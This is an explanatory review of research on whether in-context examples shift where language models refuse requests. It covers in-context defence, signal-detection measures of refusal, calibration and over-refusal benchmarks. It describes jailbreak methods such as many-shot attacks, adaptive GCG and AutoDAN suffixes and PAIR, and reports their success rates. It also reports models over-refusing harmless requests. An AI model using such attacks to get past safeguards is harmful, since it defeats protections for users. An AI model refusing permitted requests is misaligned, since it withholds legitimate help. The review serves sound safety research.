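# Can in-context examples reliably steer where a language model draws safety lines?

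## What a refusal boundary is and what steering it reliably would mean

A large language model is a program that generates text by continuing a given text, called the prompt. Chat assistants built on such models answer most requests and refuse some, typically those that would help someone do harm. The refusal boundary is the division between the two. Training mostly determines where it lies, but the prompt can also move it. A simple way to try this is to put sample exchanges before the real request, with the assistant answering some requests and refusing others. A company that wants a stricter or looser assistant can do this without retraining the model, and so can a user who wants to remove the refusals.

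### Examples in the prompt

Each sample exchange is called a demonstration, an example or a shot. In-context learning is the change in behaviour that comes from the prompt alone, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) writes the model's input as [x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x_new], where each x is a request and each y its reply, and the model supplies y_new. Earlier work mostly used in-context learning to teach one narrow task, such as sorting reviews into good and bad. Wei and colleagues applied it to safety in general. The sample requests could be about anything harmful, and shared with the new request only the question of whether to refuse. They named the protective version in-context defence, which adds a few refused harmful requests to the prompt.

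A harmless prompt of the same kind, for an assistant on a cookery website, could contain three examples and a new question:

- How long should I boil an egg? → Seven minutes gives a soft yolk.
- Can I freeze cooked rice? → Yes, for about a month.
- Which shares should I buy? → Sorry, I can only help with cooking.
- How do I fix a dripping tap? →

If the model declines to discuss the tap, it may have picked up the rule that this assistant handles only cooking, or it may have repeated the kind of reply that came last, a tendency known as recency bias. Majority-label bias, a pull towards the most frequent kind of reply, would have led it to give plumbing advice, since two of the three examples give answers. Adding a question about roasting a chicken separates the three explanations. A model following the rule would refuse the tap question and answer the chicken question, one with recency bias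 would refuse both, and one with majority-label bias would answer both.

Examples like these can sit in the system prompt, the text a deployer (the business running the assistant) uses to set the model's role and rules before a conversation starts. They can also appear as earlier turns of the conversation, as they do in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026).

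### Where refusals come from

A freshly pretrained model has no particular habit of refusing requests; it develops one in later training stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate sample replies, including refusals. In preference optimisation, they take pairs of replies to the same request and train the model to favour the better-rated one; direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. Not every developer uses all three stages or follows this order. The open model OLMo-3.1-32B went through all three in this order, and saved versions from each stage are available. Dai and Patel used these versions to see at which stage the model's response to in-context examples changes.

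A refusal boundary can separate two requests for the same information. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's older practice as teaching a refusal boundary in the strict sense, where the model either complies in full or refuses outright depending on the user's apparent intent. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o3 model gave a detailed answer to a neutrally worded question about igniting pyrotechnics but refused one that sought the same technical figures and sounded more like a plan.

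For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe reply therefore earned nothing however helpful it was, while a refusal with useful alternatives still earned something. A model trained this way can give general, non-operational help instead of fully complying or refusing. This makes "boundary" a simplification, but the term is still workable because some requests do get a plain refusal.

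### Counting refusals

Finding the boundary requires testing requests from both sides of it. For the harmful side, many studies use AdvBench, a set of 520 requests written by a language model. AdvBench is repetitive. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests in it for bomb-making instructions. For the broader *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) condensed the usage policies of four AI companies and then wrote 510 harmful behaviours by hand, 400 in text and 110 involving images.

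Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones lie on the other side of the boundary, and refusing them is over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions with alarming vocabulary and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ as little as possible. For example, it pairs killing a Python process (a running computer program) with killing a person. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench* to be larger and harder, because models like Llama-3-70b were by then answering nearly all of XSTest's safe questions. They had one model write harmful requests and rewrite each into several harmless ones, then kept only the rewrites that a majority of three other models judged safe. They estimate that a little under 2% of the prompts that pass this filter are still toxic. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several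 leading models refused, plus 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything.

A person or a program must then label the replies. The crudest method is to search for stock phrases. Röttger and colleagues found that this counted GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal, because the reply began by saying sorry to hear about the hamster. On their safe prompts, phrase matching classed 13.2% of GPT-4's replies as refusals, while hand labelling found 6.4% full refusals and 2% partial ones. Most recent work uses another language model as the judge. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced one that labels harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals as three separate tasks. Dai and Patel used its refusal label to compute their compliance rate, the share of requests not refused.

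That rate does not measure harm, because a reply can avoid refusing and still be evasive, wrong, or safe. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored the same type of attack in two ways over 150 request-model pairs. A search for refusal phrases gave an attack success rate of 96.0%, while a judge that also looked at the substance of the reply gave 2.7%. They read 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 merely restated the request.

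The substance-based judge followed a rubric by Souly and colleagues, which scores a reply as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

with every component between 0 and 1. A refusal scores zero and so does fluent nonsense. Against human ratings on the same scale, phrase matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average, and the rubric by 0.01. Souly and colleagues attribute much of the gap to a side effect: attacks that get past a model's refusals tend to make it less capable too.

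There are also harmless reasons for not refusing. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) sorted replies from 13 models into six kinds and found that about a third asked for clarification, roughly twice as many as refused. A count that only separates refusals from non-refusals puts all of these requests for clarification with the non-refusals.

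Harm is also harder to judge consistently than refusal. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran two judges over replies from 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. For one model, the harmful-compliance rate was ten times higher under one judge than under the other. Other papers found smaller gaps. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports 94 to 95% agreement between judges on refusals and 85 to 91% on harmful compliance. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a judge and a human annotator agreed well on both, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 for refusal and 0.86 for unsafe compliance.

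*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst result, with automatic judges of harm doing only slightly better than chance on replies produced under attack. The human labellers saw only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the easy cases, so the result probably exaggerates how bad judges are overall. Still, the compliance rate seems more reliable than the judged harm rate, provided readers don't treat a ten-point rise in compliance as a ten-point rise in harm.

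### Moving the threshold or telling requests apart

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless requests that resemble them. A deployer tries two sets of examples, and the model refuses 98 of the harmful requests with either set. Someone who tests only harmful requests would conclude that the two sets work equally well. The invented figures below also include the harmless requests.

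| Prompt | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Set A | 98 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 2.58 | −0.76 |
| Set B | 98 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 3.34 | −0.39 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for observers who must report a faint signal against noise. Picture every request as having a score for how harmful it looks to the model. Harmful requests score higher on average, the two groups overlap, and the model refuses whatever lies above some threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines d′ as the distance between the two groups in units of their spread, and the criterion c as the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Gupta and Tanwisuth apply both to refusals:

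d′ = z(harmful refused) − z(harmless refused)

c = −½ [z(harmful refused) + z(harmless refused)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28, and their difference is the 2.56 in the top row. A lower c means the model is more likely to refuse any request.

Set A produced eight more correct refusals and twenty more wrong ones. Its d′ is practically unchanged, so this is only a threshold shift. Set B did not change the number of harmless requests refused and raised d′ by more than 0.75, which is better discrimination. Its c also falls, because the groups have moved apart and the midpoint between them has moved too. With only 100 requests of each kind, the sampling error on each d′ is around 0.3, so a real experiment of this size would barely detect the gain. The formulas also assume that both groups have the same spread, but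 they are useful even if that isn't exactly true.

Threshold shifts of this sort do happen. Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2 with and without its original system prompt, which emphasized safety. With the prompt, the model fully refused 99.5% of the unsafe questions and 38% of the safe ones; without it, the rates were 97.5% and 14%. Those rates give a d′ of about 2.9 with the prompt and 3.0 without. The prompt made the model refuse far more readily and, if anything, made it slightly worse at telling safe questions from unsafe ones, though the difference on unsafe questions comes from only four of them. In 2026, Gupta and Tanwisuth found much the same with written instructions. As they went from vague wording to explicit rules, and then to explicit rules with a default for doubtful cases, c fell from 0.51 to 0.36 while d′ stayed close to 2.4. They tested three frontier models on no more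 than 30 requests each, so the result rests mainly on the ten open-weight models.

Stricter models don't have to over-refuse. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues did find a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones, which looks like a single trade-off. But Al Hasan and Biswas, using other models and a wider mix of tests, found essentially no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (−0.03). In their OR-Bench results, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 0.16% of toxic ones, while Airavata-7B did worse on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%. Training can evidently make a model better at telling toxic prompts from harmless ones, but it is much less clear whether a handful of examples in a prompt can.

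### What would count as reliable

Examples that steer the boundary reliably would have to pass four tests.

In-context examples should change refusals only for the requests the deployer has in mind, without adding over-refusal. Cui and colleagues point out that ordinary prompts drawn at random hardly ever trigger a refusal, so checking for over-refusal requires harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest or OR-Bench.

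The examples should also work in any order, and with others of the same kind in their place, because a safety policy shouldn't depend on which example happened to come last. This is a demanding test. Dai and Patel gave models 32 harmless and 32 harmful requests, all answered, and changed only their order. The compliance rate on new harmful requests shifted by about 13, 19 and 35 percentage points in three models and hardly at all in a fourth.

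The examples should keep their effect even when later text in the conversation works against it. Some of that text may be hostile, as in a many-shot attack, where a long series of harmful requests, each followed by a compliant answer, makes the model less likely to refuse.

To steer the boundary reliably, the examples should also have a similar effect across models. Deployers change models often, and if the same examples made one model refuse more and another refuse less, deployers would have to retest them with each change.

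Researchers have defended, or at least suggested, four answers to whether examples can do all this. The first is that a few well-chosen refusals are enough to make a model safer. The second is that the effect of examples depends mostly on how many of them show compliance and which come last, regardless of their topic. The third is that examples are evidence about what kind of assistant the model should be, which the model weighs against its training. The fourth is that training and written rules should set the line because examples are too unreliable to do so.

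## The case that a few refusal examples are enough

A developer can add two refused requests to a prompt in minutes, whereas retraining takes data, computing power and access to the model's weights, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, point out that prompt-based methods work through an ordinary interface and that a developer can log, compare and easily withdraw them. A company can respond to a new attack without waiting for a new model. It can also set different safety lines for different customers, such as a stricter one for a bank, while using the same model.

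Examples may also convey a line that is hard to write down as a rule. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, imagine an instructor whose students must attack a simple website that they host themselves. A rule against helping with cyberattacks forbids this harmless exercise, and adding enough exceptions to allow it soon makes the rule unwieldy. Lawyers have the same problem with statutes, so they rely on precedents to show how a statute applies to particular facts.

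Jin and colleagues tested the idea by asking three models to reason about safety before replying. One prompt contained a long list of rules, and the other a short general rule with illustrative cases. The prompt with cases did better than the long rules in every comparison. On plain harmful requests, Llama-3-8B had a harm score of 2.28 out of 100 with the long rules and 0.00 with the cases. Under an automated attack called PAIR, the scores were 63.78 and 58.22. However, the same model scored only 38.41 under that attack with neither prompt, so both prompts did worse than no prompt. The two prompts also differed in how many rules they contained, so it is hard to attribute the difference between them to the cases alone.

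### Two refusals against four attacks

Wei and colleagues introduced in-context defence. They put randomly chosen harmful requests from AdvBench to the open model Vicuna, without any attack, and collected its refusals. They then placed one or two of these exchanges before each test request. They tested this on three open models of about 7 billion parameters and on GPT-4. The table gives attack success rates without the defence and with two examples.

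| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred suffixes | 60% → 4% | 21% → 0% | 35% → 21% | 1% → 0% |
| PAIR | 59% → 48% | 26% → 2% | 43% → 12% | 20% → 2% |
| GCG, adapted to the defence | 95% → 75% | 38% → 20% | 63% → 24% | not tested |
| AutoDAN, adapted to the defence | 91% → 81% | 54% → 27% | 55% → 23% | not tested |

Transferred suffixes are strings of text that the researchers developed on other models and appended to the request. They developed the adapted attacks with the safe examples already in the prompt, which is a much harder test.

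Every attack success rate fell, and two examples did better than a written reminder to be safe, which left Vicuna at 39% under transferred suffixes. The size of the effect varied widely by attack and model. On Vicuna, two refusals nearly eliminated the transferred-suffix attack but barely affected PAIR, which had been just as successful. On Qwen, PAIR's success rate fell far more than that of the transferred suffixes. The adapted GCG attack still succeeded 40% of the time on average across the three open models, down from 65%.

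The examples and the test requests both came from AdvBench, which has many near-duplicates of the bomb-making request that Wei and colleagues print as their sample. This probably makes the defence look a little more effective than it is, but it can't explain a drop of 56 percentage points.

The examples hardly changed the models' general ability. With two examples, Vicuna's average on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, fell from 70.3 to 69.8, and GPT-4's rose from 88.1 to 89.4. On MT-Bench, which rates helpfulness in conversation out of 10, Vicuna's score fell from 6.68 to 6.59 and GPT-4's rose from 8.89 to 9.24. Wei and colleagues concluded that their defence avoids the main drawback of filters, which is that they reject harmless prompts. That conclusion doesn't follow, because neither benchmark is designed to include harmless requests that look harmful, and Wei and colleagues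 never measured over-refusal.

A similar defence did have side effects. Si and colleagues tested a prompt that combines a short written policy with one answered harmless request and one refused harmful request. With this prompt, Mistral-7B refused 99% of harmful requests, up from 67.5%, and the success rate of transferred GCG attacks fell from 78% to 1%. But the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 55.6% to 32.8%, and it refused more harmless requests. The written policy may have caused some of the benefit and some of the damage. Si and colleagues also surveyed 27 papers on methods that need no training. Of these, 22 aimed to reduce unsafe output or resist attacks, but few checked for side effects.

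### Why so few examples might suffice

Wei and colleagues also offered a theory. They treat the model as a mixture of two parts, one that produces harmful replies and one that produces safe replies:

P = λ P_H + (1 − λ) P_S

Here λ is the weight of the harmful part, which safety training makes small. Replies already in the prompt are evidence about which part is producing the conversation. Suppose each safe reply is at least e^Δ times as likely under the safe part as under the harmful part. After k safe examples, the odds on the harmful part are then at most

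λ / (1 − λ) × e^(−kΔ)

Each refusal example multiplies the odds of the harmful part by at most a fixed factor below one, so that part's weight shrinks exponentially as examples are added. Harmful examples have the opposite effect.

The theorem turns this into a number of examples. Let ε be the permitted gap in expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the whole model and the part that the examples favour. To bring the model within ε of its harmful part, it is enough to have

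k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

harmful examples. To bring it within ε of its safe part, it is enough to have

k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε))

safe ones. With Δ = 1, λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the first sum is 0.69 + 4.61 + 3.00 = 8.30, which means nine harmful examples. The second is 0.69 + 0.01 + 3.00 = 3.70, which means four safe ones. The difference comes almost entirely from ln(1/λ): harmful examples have to overcome the model's safety training, while safe examples push it the way it already leans. Wei and colleagues see this asymmetry in their own experiments, where one or two refusals had a large effect and attacks needed more examples.

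These numbers of examples are sufficient, but the four safe examples aren't necessary. Without any examples, a model with λ = 0.01 gives its harmful part a weight of only 1%, so it is already within 0.05 of its safe part. A model needs defending when it is under attack, but the theorem has no term for an attack suffix.

A crude way to add an attack is to assume that it only raises λ, and to treat the attack success rate as the weight of the harmful part. On Vicuna, two examples cut the rate from 60% to 4%, which takes the odds from 1.5 to about 0.04, so Δ is about 1.8. Under PAIR, the rate fell from 59% to 48%, so Δ is about 0.2. But Δ is supposed to depend on the model and the examples, and the main thing that changed between these results was the attack. Pooling many requests into one rate distorts both values of Δ, but a gap this large suggests that attacks do more than raise λ.

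The proof rests on three assumptions. The first is that the requests are equally likely under both parts, so that only the replies count as evidence. The second is that each reply favours its own part by at least Δ. The third and most important is that each part answers a request in the same way whatever came earlier in the conversation. This reduces the evidence to a product with one factor per example. A product is the same in any order, so the theory predicts that shuffling the examples will change nothing. The order effects that Dai and Patel measured are hard to reconcile with this prediction.

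The theory also implies that adding a refused harmful request never makes a model less safe. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, found that it sometimes does. They added three refusals to a safety prompt and ran six attacks on AdvBench requests. The refusals raised Qwen-7B-Chat's share of safe replies by 4.5 points when the prompt gave the model the role of a safe assistant, but lowered it by 13.6 points when the prompt described safe replies as the model's task. For Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, the share fell with both prompts, by 13.2 and 15.9 points.

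Wang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task instruction. The evidence that examples reinforce a role is thin. Across four datasets, adding refusal examples to the role prompt changed safety by an average of −0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 5.4. Wang and colleagues also never tested the examples without a written prompt, so their results don't overturn the falls that Wei and colleagues measured. The results do show that a deployer can't assume an extra refusal example is harmless.

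### Models with no safety training

Evidence from base models, which have had pretraining but no training as assistants, also supports this view. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared Llama-2-7b with its chat version one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 77.7% of positions, the chat model's choice was also the base model's first choice. The differences were mostly stylistic, including words such as "sorry" and "cannot" that often begin a refusal. If assistant training mainly changes how replies are phrased, a prompt might do much the same.

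URIAL puts a system prompt and three fixed examples before the request. In one example, the assistant declines a question about torturing a friend and offers constructive advice instead. On Llama-2-7b, the safety score rose from 1.57 out of 5 with a bare template to 4.29 with the three examples and 4.97 with eight. The chat version of the model, which had gone through full safety training, scored 5.00.

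The examples don't account for all of the safety gain. On the larger Llama-2-70b, the system prompt and a single example about renewable energy, with no refusal in it, raised safety from 1.50 to 4.88. The smaller model seems to need more help. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) measured a safety score of 2.24 for Llama-2-7b with the URIAL system prompt alone and 4.42 with the three examples added.

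Hua and colleagues then tried to find out what makes an example effective. They scored candidates by how much each one changed a base model's replies to 50 test requests, had GPT-4o rewrite the best ones in various styles, and searched for good sets of three. Refusals that go on to offer useful information improved safety most. With three helpful answers as examples, Llama-2-7b scored 2.81 for safety; with two helpful answers and one such refusal, it scored 4.45. The same change raised Mistral-7b's score from 4.13 to 4.89, and OLMo-7B's from 1.79 to only 2.69. OLMo's short input limit had forced the researchers to cut some of the text, which may have weakened the examples.

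A single refusal example can therefore greatly improve the safety of a model that rarely refuses. It is less clear how much one would help a deployer who wants to move the safety line in one particular place, using a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests. The safety scores for both methods also come only from harmful requests, so they don't measure over-refusal.

### Choosing the examples

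Some results suggest that it hardly matters how carefully the few examples are chosen. When Lin and colleagues gave Mistral-7b a different set of three, its safety score went from 4.92 to 4.93. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) reports that random sets of three from a carefully curated dataset matched or beat URIAL's handmade examples, though the test was of instruction following in general. Hua and colleagues found that their best type of set improved safety almost equally whether they started from random candidates or top-ranked ones, with gains of 2.23 and 2.24 points.

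Those random candidates still went through the rewriting and the search, which seem to matter more than the ranking. When Hua and colleagues combined the three examples with the best individual scores, one of them from the safety pool, Llama-2-7b's safety score was only 2.55. A deployer who picks a sensible-looking refusal without rewriting it or running the search might get a much weaker result than the headline figures.

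Another approach is to search a store of past exchanges for the examples most similar to each new request. In early tests, Llama-2-7b scored far lower on safety with retrieved examples than with fixed sets, at 2.17 in Lin and colleagues' tests and 2.75 in Hua and colleagues'. Lin and colleagues searched 800,000 general instruction-and-reply pairs, where the closest match to a harmful request is not necessarily a refusal.

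Two papers from 2026 are more encouraging, although they study related tasks. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, three retrieved examples improved the truthfulness and accountability of personal advice about twice as much as three random ones. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* added retrieved cases to a system that checks images against written safety rules, and performance improved in all four domains, by at most 2.4 points. The largest gains were in advertising and construction, where a decision more often depends on context that the rule doesn't spell out. This modestly supports the idea that examples can show what is hard to put into words.

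The closest test of whether retrieved examples help a model draw a safety line more accurately comes from content moderation. For each post, Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, gave two models the five most similar posts that moderators had already decided on. Both models return a decision or a probability instead of written text, so researchers can measure how well they tell harmful posts from harmless ones separately from the threshold for flagging. The precedents generally improved this ability in one model, Jev. They often changed how many posts the other model, Laya, flagged without making it better at picking the right ones.

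## The case that examples work through label counts and position

On the sceptical view, in-context examples usually shift a model's threshold without improving its judgement, as the precedents did with the moderation model Laya. The model copies whichever kind of reply is most common in the prompt or came last. A prompt full of refusals then makes the model more likely to refuse any request, which lowers the attack success rate even if it has learned nothing about which requests are harmful.

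### Three biases in GPT-3

The view goes back to experiments on sorting text into categories. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates chat assistants, a few film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label new ones. With four examples, changing only their order could raise the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

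Zhao and colleagues traced this instability to majority-label bias, recency bias and a third tendency, common-token bias, which favours words that were frequent in the pretraining text. In one prompt, three positive reviews were followed by one negative review, so the first two biases favoured opposite labels. Nearly 90% of the model's predictions were negative, although half of the test reviews were positive, which means the last example outweighed the other three.

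The same biases appeared when GPT-3 had to name a fact instead of choosing a label. It repeated one of the four answers in the prompt 50.2% of the time, about twice as often as it should have. It overused the last example's answer by 16.1 percentage points and the first example's by 8.5. In a topic test with equal numbers of each category, GPT-3 showed common-token bias, choosing "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

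These biases mostly moved the model's threshold. With one of the prompts, GPT-3 gave nearly every review a high probability of being positive, so it made many mistakes at the usual cut-off of 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.68, it would have been right 94% of the time. The model could still distinguish good reviews from bad ones, and the prompt had only shifted the point at which it labelled a review positive. If refusals work the same way, examples will change the criterion c but not d′, the measure of discrimination.

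### Wrong labels and shuffled examples

A year later, an experiment seemed to show that models hardly use the link between an example and its label. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six models 16 examples each and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets, performance fell by only 0 to 5 points. Even when every label was wrong, the models usually kept most of the benefit of having examples. They benefited from seeing which labels were possible, what the inputs looked like and how the two were laid out.

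If this applies to refusals, the model would learn from a prompt that "sorry, I can't help" is an available reply, but not when to use it. But the content of the examples also mattered. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences, performance dropped by 3 to 16 points in several set-ups.

Later work found that labels can matter a great deal. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports a gap of up to 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels, for the model GPT-J on a hate-speech dataset. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by an average of about 0.3 points for each percentage point of wrong labels, but the figure varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one dataset.

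Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on newer models by swapping all the labels. With eight correctly labelled film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5%; with the labels swapped, it scored 47.4%, which is near chance. The model therefore neither ignored the pairing, which would have left its score about the same, nor fully learned the reversed rule, which would have brought its score close to zero. On hate speech, swapped examples lowered accuracy much more than correct ones raised it: eight correct examples raised it from 66.4% to 66.8%, while swapped ones lowered it to 53.7%.

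The evidence on order also doesn't fully fit a simple recency bias. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four reviews, two positive and two negative, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. The bad orders mostly made the model choose one label far too often, as the bias account predicts. But one order that scored 88.7% on a GPT-2 model scored 51.6% on a smaller version. Lu and colleagues then compared only the patterns of labels, such as two positives followed by two negatives, and found no pattern that worked well across models. If every model simply followed the last label, the same patterns should have worked well for all of them.

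### How attention could produce both biases

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, looked for the cause inside two older models, Llama-7B and GPT-J. A language model contains many attention heads, components that collect information from earlier positions in the text. Each head gives every earlier position p a weight α and adds up the information v that it finds there:

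output = Σ αₚ vₚ

An attention head gives each position in the prompt a weight, and the weights sum to one. Yu and Ananiadou labelled the examples "foo" and "bar" so that the model couldn't rely on the labels' usual meanings. They found 12 heads, about 1% of the total, that accounted for much of the model's ability to label new inputs. Disabling the relevant ones cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. In these heads, the information at each label's position mostly identified the label, and the weight on that position reflected how closely the new input resembled that example.

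Adding up the weights for each label produces majority-label bias, because a label that appears three times collects three weights and so tends to have a larger total. Recency bias arises because the model also encodes each word's position, which raises the weights on later positions. To use invented numbers, if three positive examples receive weights of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 and a final negative example receives 0.55, the negative label wins by 0.55 to 0.45, much as it did in GPT-3.

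Two targeted changes partly support this explanation. Strengthening the signal from the scarcer label reduced the accuracy changes caused by unbalanced examples by 22% on average, and removing the positional term from the 12 heads reduced the variation between example orders by 17%. Most of both biases remained. Yu and Ananiadou suspect that earlier layers also contribute to recency bias, because position affects how they gather information about the new input. In their account, content also matters, because an example similar to the new request gets more weight than an unrelated one.

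### Correcting the bias

If a prompt only shifts the threshold, it should be possible to measure the shift and undo it. Zhao and colleagues' method, contextual calibration, does this without any extra labelled data:

1. Keep the examples in the prompt, but replace the new input with something empty, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability that the model gives each label. Any preference is assumed to come from the prompt or the model, since the input contains nothing to judge.
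3. For each real input, divide each label's probability by the probability recorded for the empty input.
4. Choose the label with the larger result.

Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs. For GPT-3 2.7B with four film reviews, mean accuracy rose from 59.1% to 79.9%.

The figures below are invented, and the labels are "refuse" and "comply". The prompt contains mostly refusals, so the model tends to refuse even an empty request. The last column rescales the results to add up to one.

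| Request | Refuse / comply, before | After dividing | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.80 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| How to kill a Python process | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.88 / 1.50 | 0.37 / 0.63 |
| How to kill a person | 0.95 / 0.05 | 1.19 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.17 |

Before calibration, the model refuses both real requests. Afterwards, it answers the one about Python and still refuses the one about murder. With two labels, calibration is equivalent to raising the threshold for refusal from 0.50 to 0.80. It doesn't change how the model ranks requests by harmfulness, so it can't help when the model ranks a harmless request as more harmful than a harmful one.

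Calibrating with an empty input can fail because that input isn't always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task where the model classifies whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, which biases the model towards "yes". Another method, which uses random words from the task's own texts, also failed on this task. Zhou and colleagues instead average the model's scores over a batch of real inputs and subtract that average from each input's scores.

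Training a model as an assistant seems to make the problem worse. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten models on 279 tasks and found that contextual calibration substantially increased label bias in the instruction-tuned ones. They propose estimating the bias from the model's predictions on the examples already in the prompt. With 8 or 16 examples, this left less bias than any other method they tried, but a good deal remained.

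### Why calibration transfers poorly to refusals

All these methods assume a short, fixed list of labels whose probabilities can be compared. A refusal can begin in hundreds of ways, and many of its opening words can also begin a helpful answer. "I" might lead to "I can't help with that" or "I would start by restarting the computer". When Zhao and colleagues' task called for generated text, they calibrated only the first token, reasoning that it nearly determined the rest of the answer in their tasks. That is a poor assumption for a chat reply. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends calibration to labels of several tokens, but still requires a list of labels in advance.

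A developer could get round this by having a judge sort whole replies into refusals and answers. But many replies, such as requests for clarification, fit neither label, and correcting a label doesn't correct the reply itself. If calibration gives "positive" as the label for a film review, the program can print that word, but if it indicates that a refused request should have been answered, the model still has to write the answer.

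It is also unclear what counts as unbiased. Contextual calibration assumes that an empty input should be equally likely to get either label. But a chat assistant should normally respond to an empty request by asking what the user wants, not refuse half the time. If it rarely refuses empty requests, calibration will treat this as a bias and make the model more likely to refuse every other request.

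Batch calibration has a similar problem. It sets the threshold at the average score of the batch, which works when the labels are roughly balanced. Real traffic consists almost entirely of harmless requests, so the average would fall in the middle of them, and the model might refuse about half. A developer could choose a balanced batch, but would need to know which requests are harmful. Retrieving examples separately for each request adds another problem, because the bias changes with every prompt. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) addresses this for classification, where measuring the bias again for each query can take too much computation.

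### Have the biases shrunk?

On ordinary tasks, order now seems to matter less than it did for GPT-3. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models of up to 27 billion parameters and the small commercial model GPT-5-nano, using ten orders of each set of examples. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points between orders and 2.3 points between different sets of examples. For GPT-3, the standard deviation between sets of four film reviews was 10.2 points in the 2.7-billion-parameter version and 3.3 points in the 175-billion-parameter version. The comparison is rough because the tasks and numbers of examples differ. Even with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten orders would typically beat the worst by about 6 points.

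Some recent models are still strongly biased toward particular label words. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) had five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters label XSTest requests as "safe" or "unsafe". With four or more examples, the base model Qwen3.5-9B answered "safe" at most 3% of the time, regardless of example order. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered "safe" 10% of the time with eight alternating examples, though its answers became more balanced with more examples. A model that gives nearly every request the same label scores about 50% on a balanced test, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from one that guesses at random.

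Neither majority-label bias nor recency bias explains the Qwen result. When the number of alternating examples was odd, "safe" appeared once more than "unsafe" and also came last, so both biases should have favoured "safe". The model still nearly always answered "unsafe". Across the 20 pairs of label words that Guo and Yuan tried, about three quarters of the collapses were toward the label the model already favoured without any examples. Contextual calibration rebalanced the two labels in 16 of 45 collapsed cases. Batch calibration did so in all 45 but recovered accuracy in only 36, because in the other nine the model's scores contained no useful information about the input.

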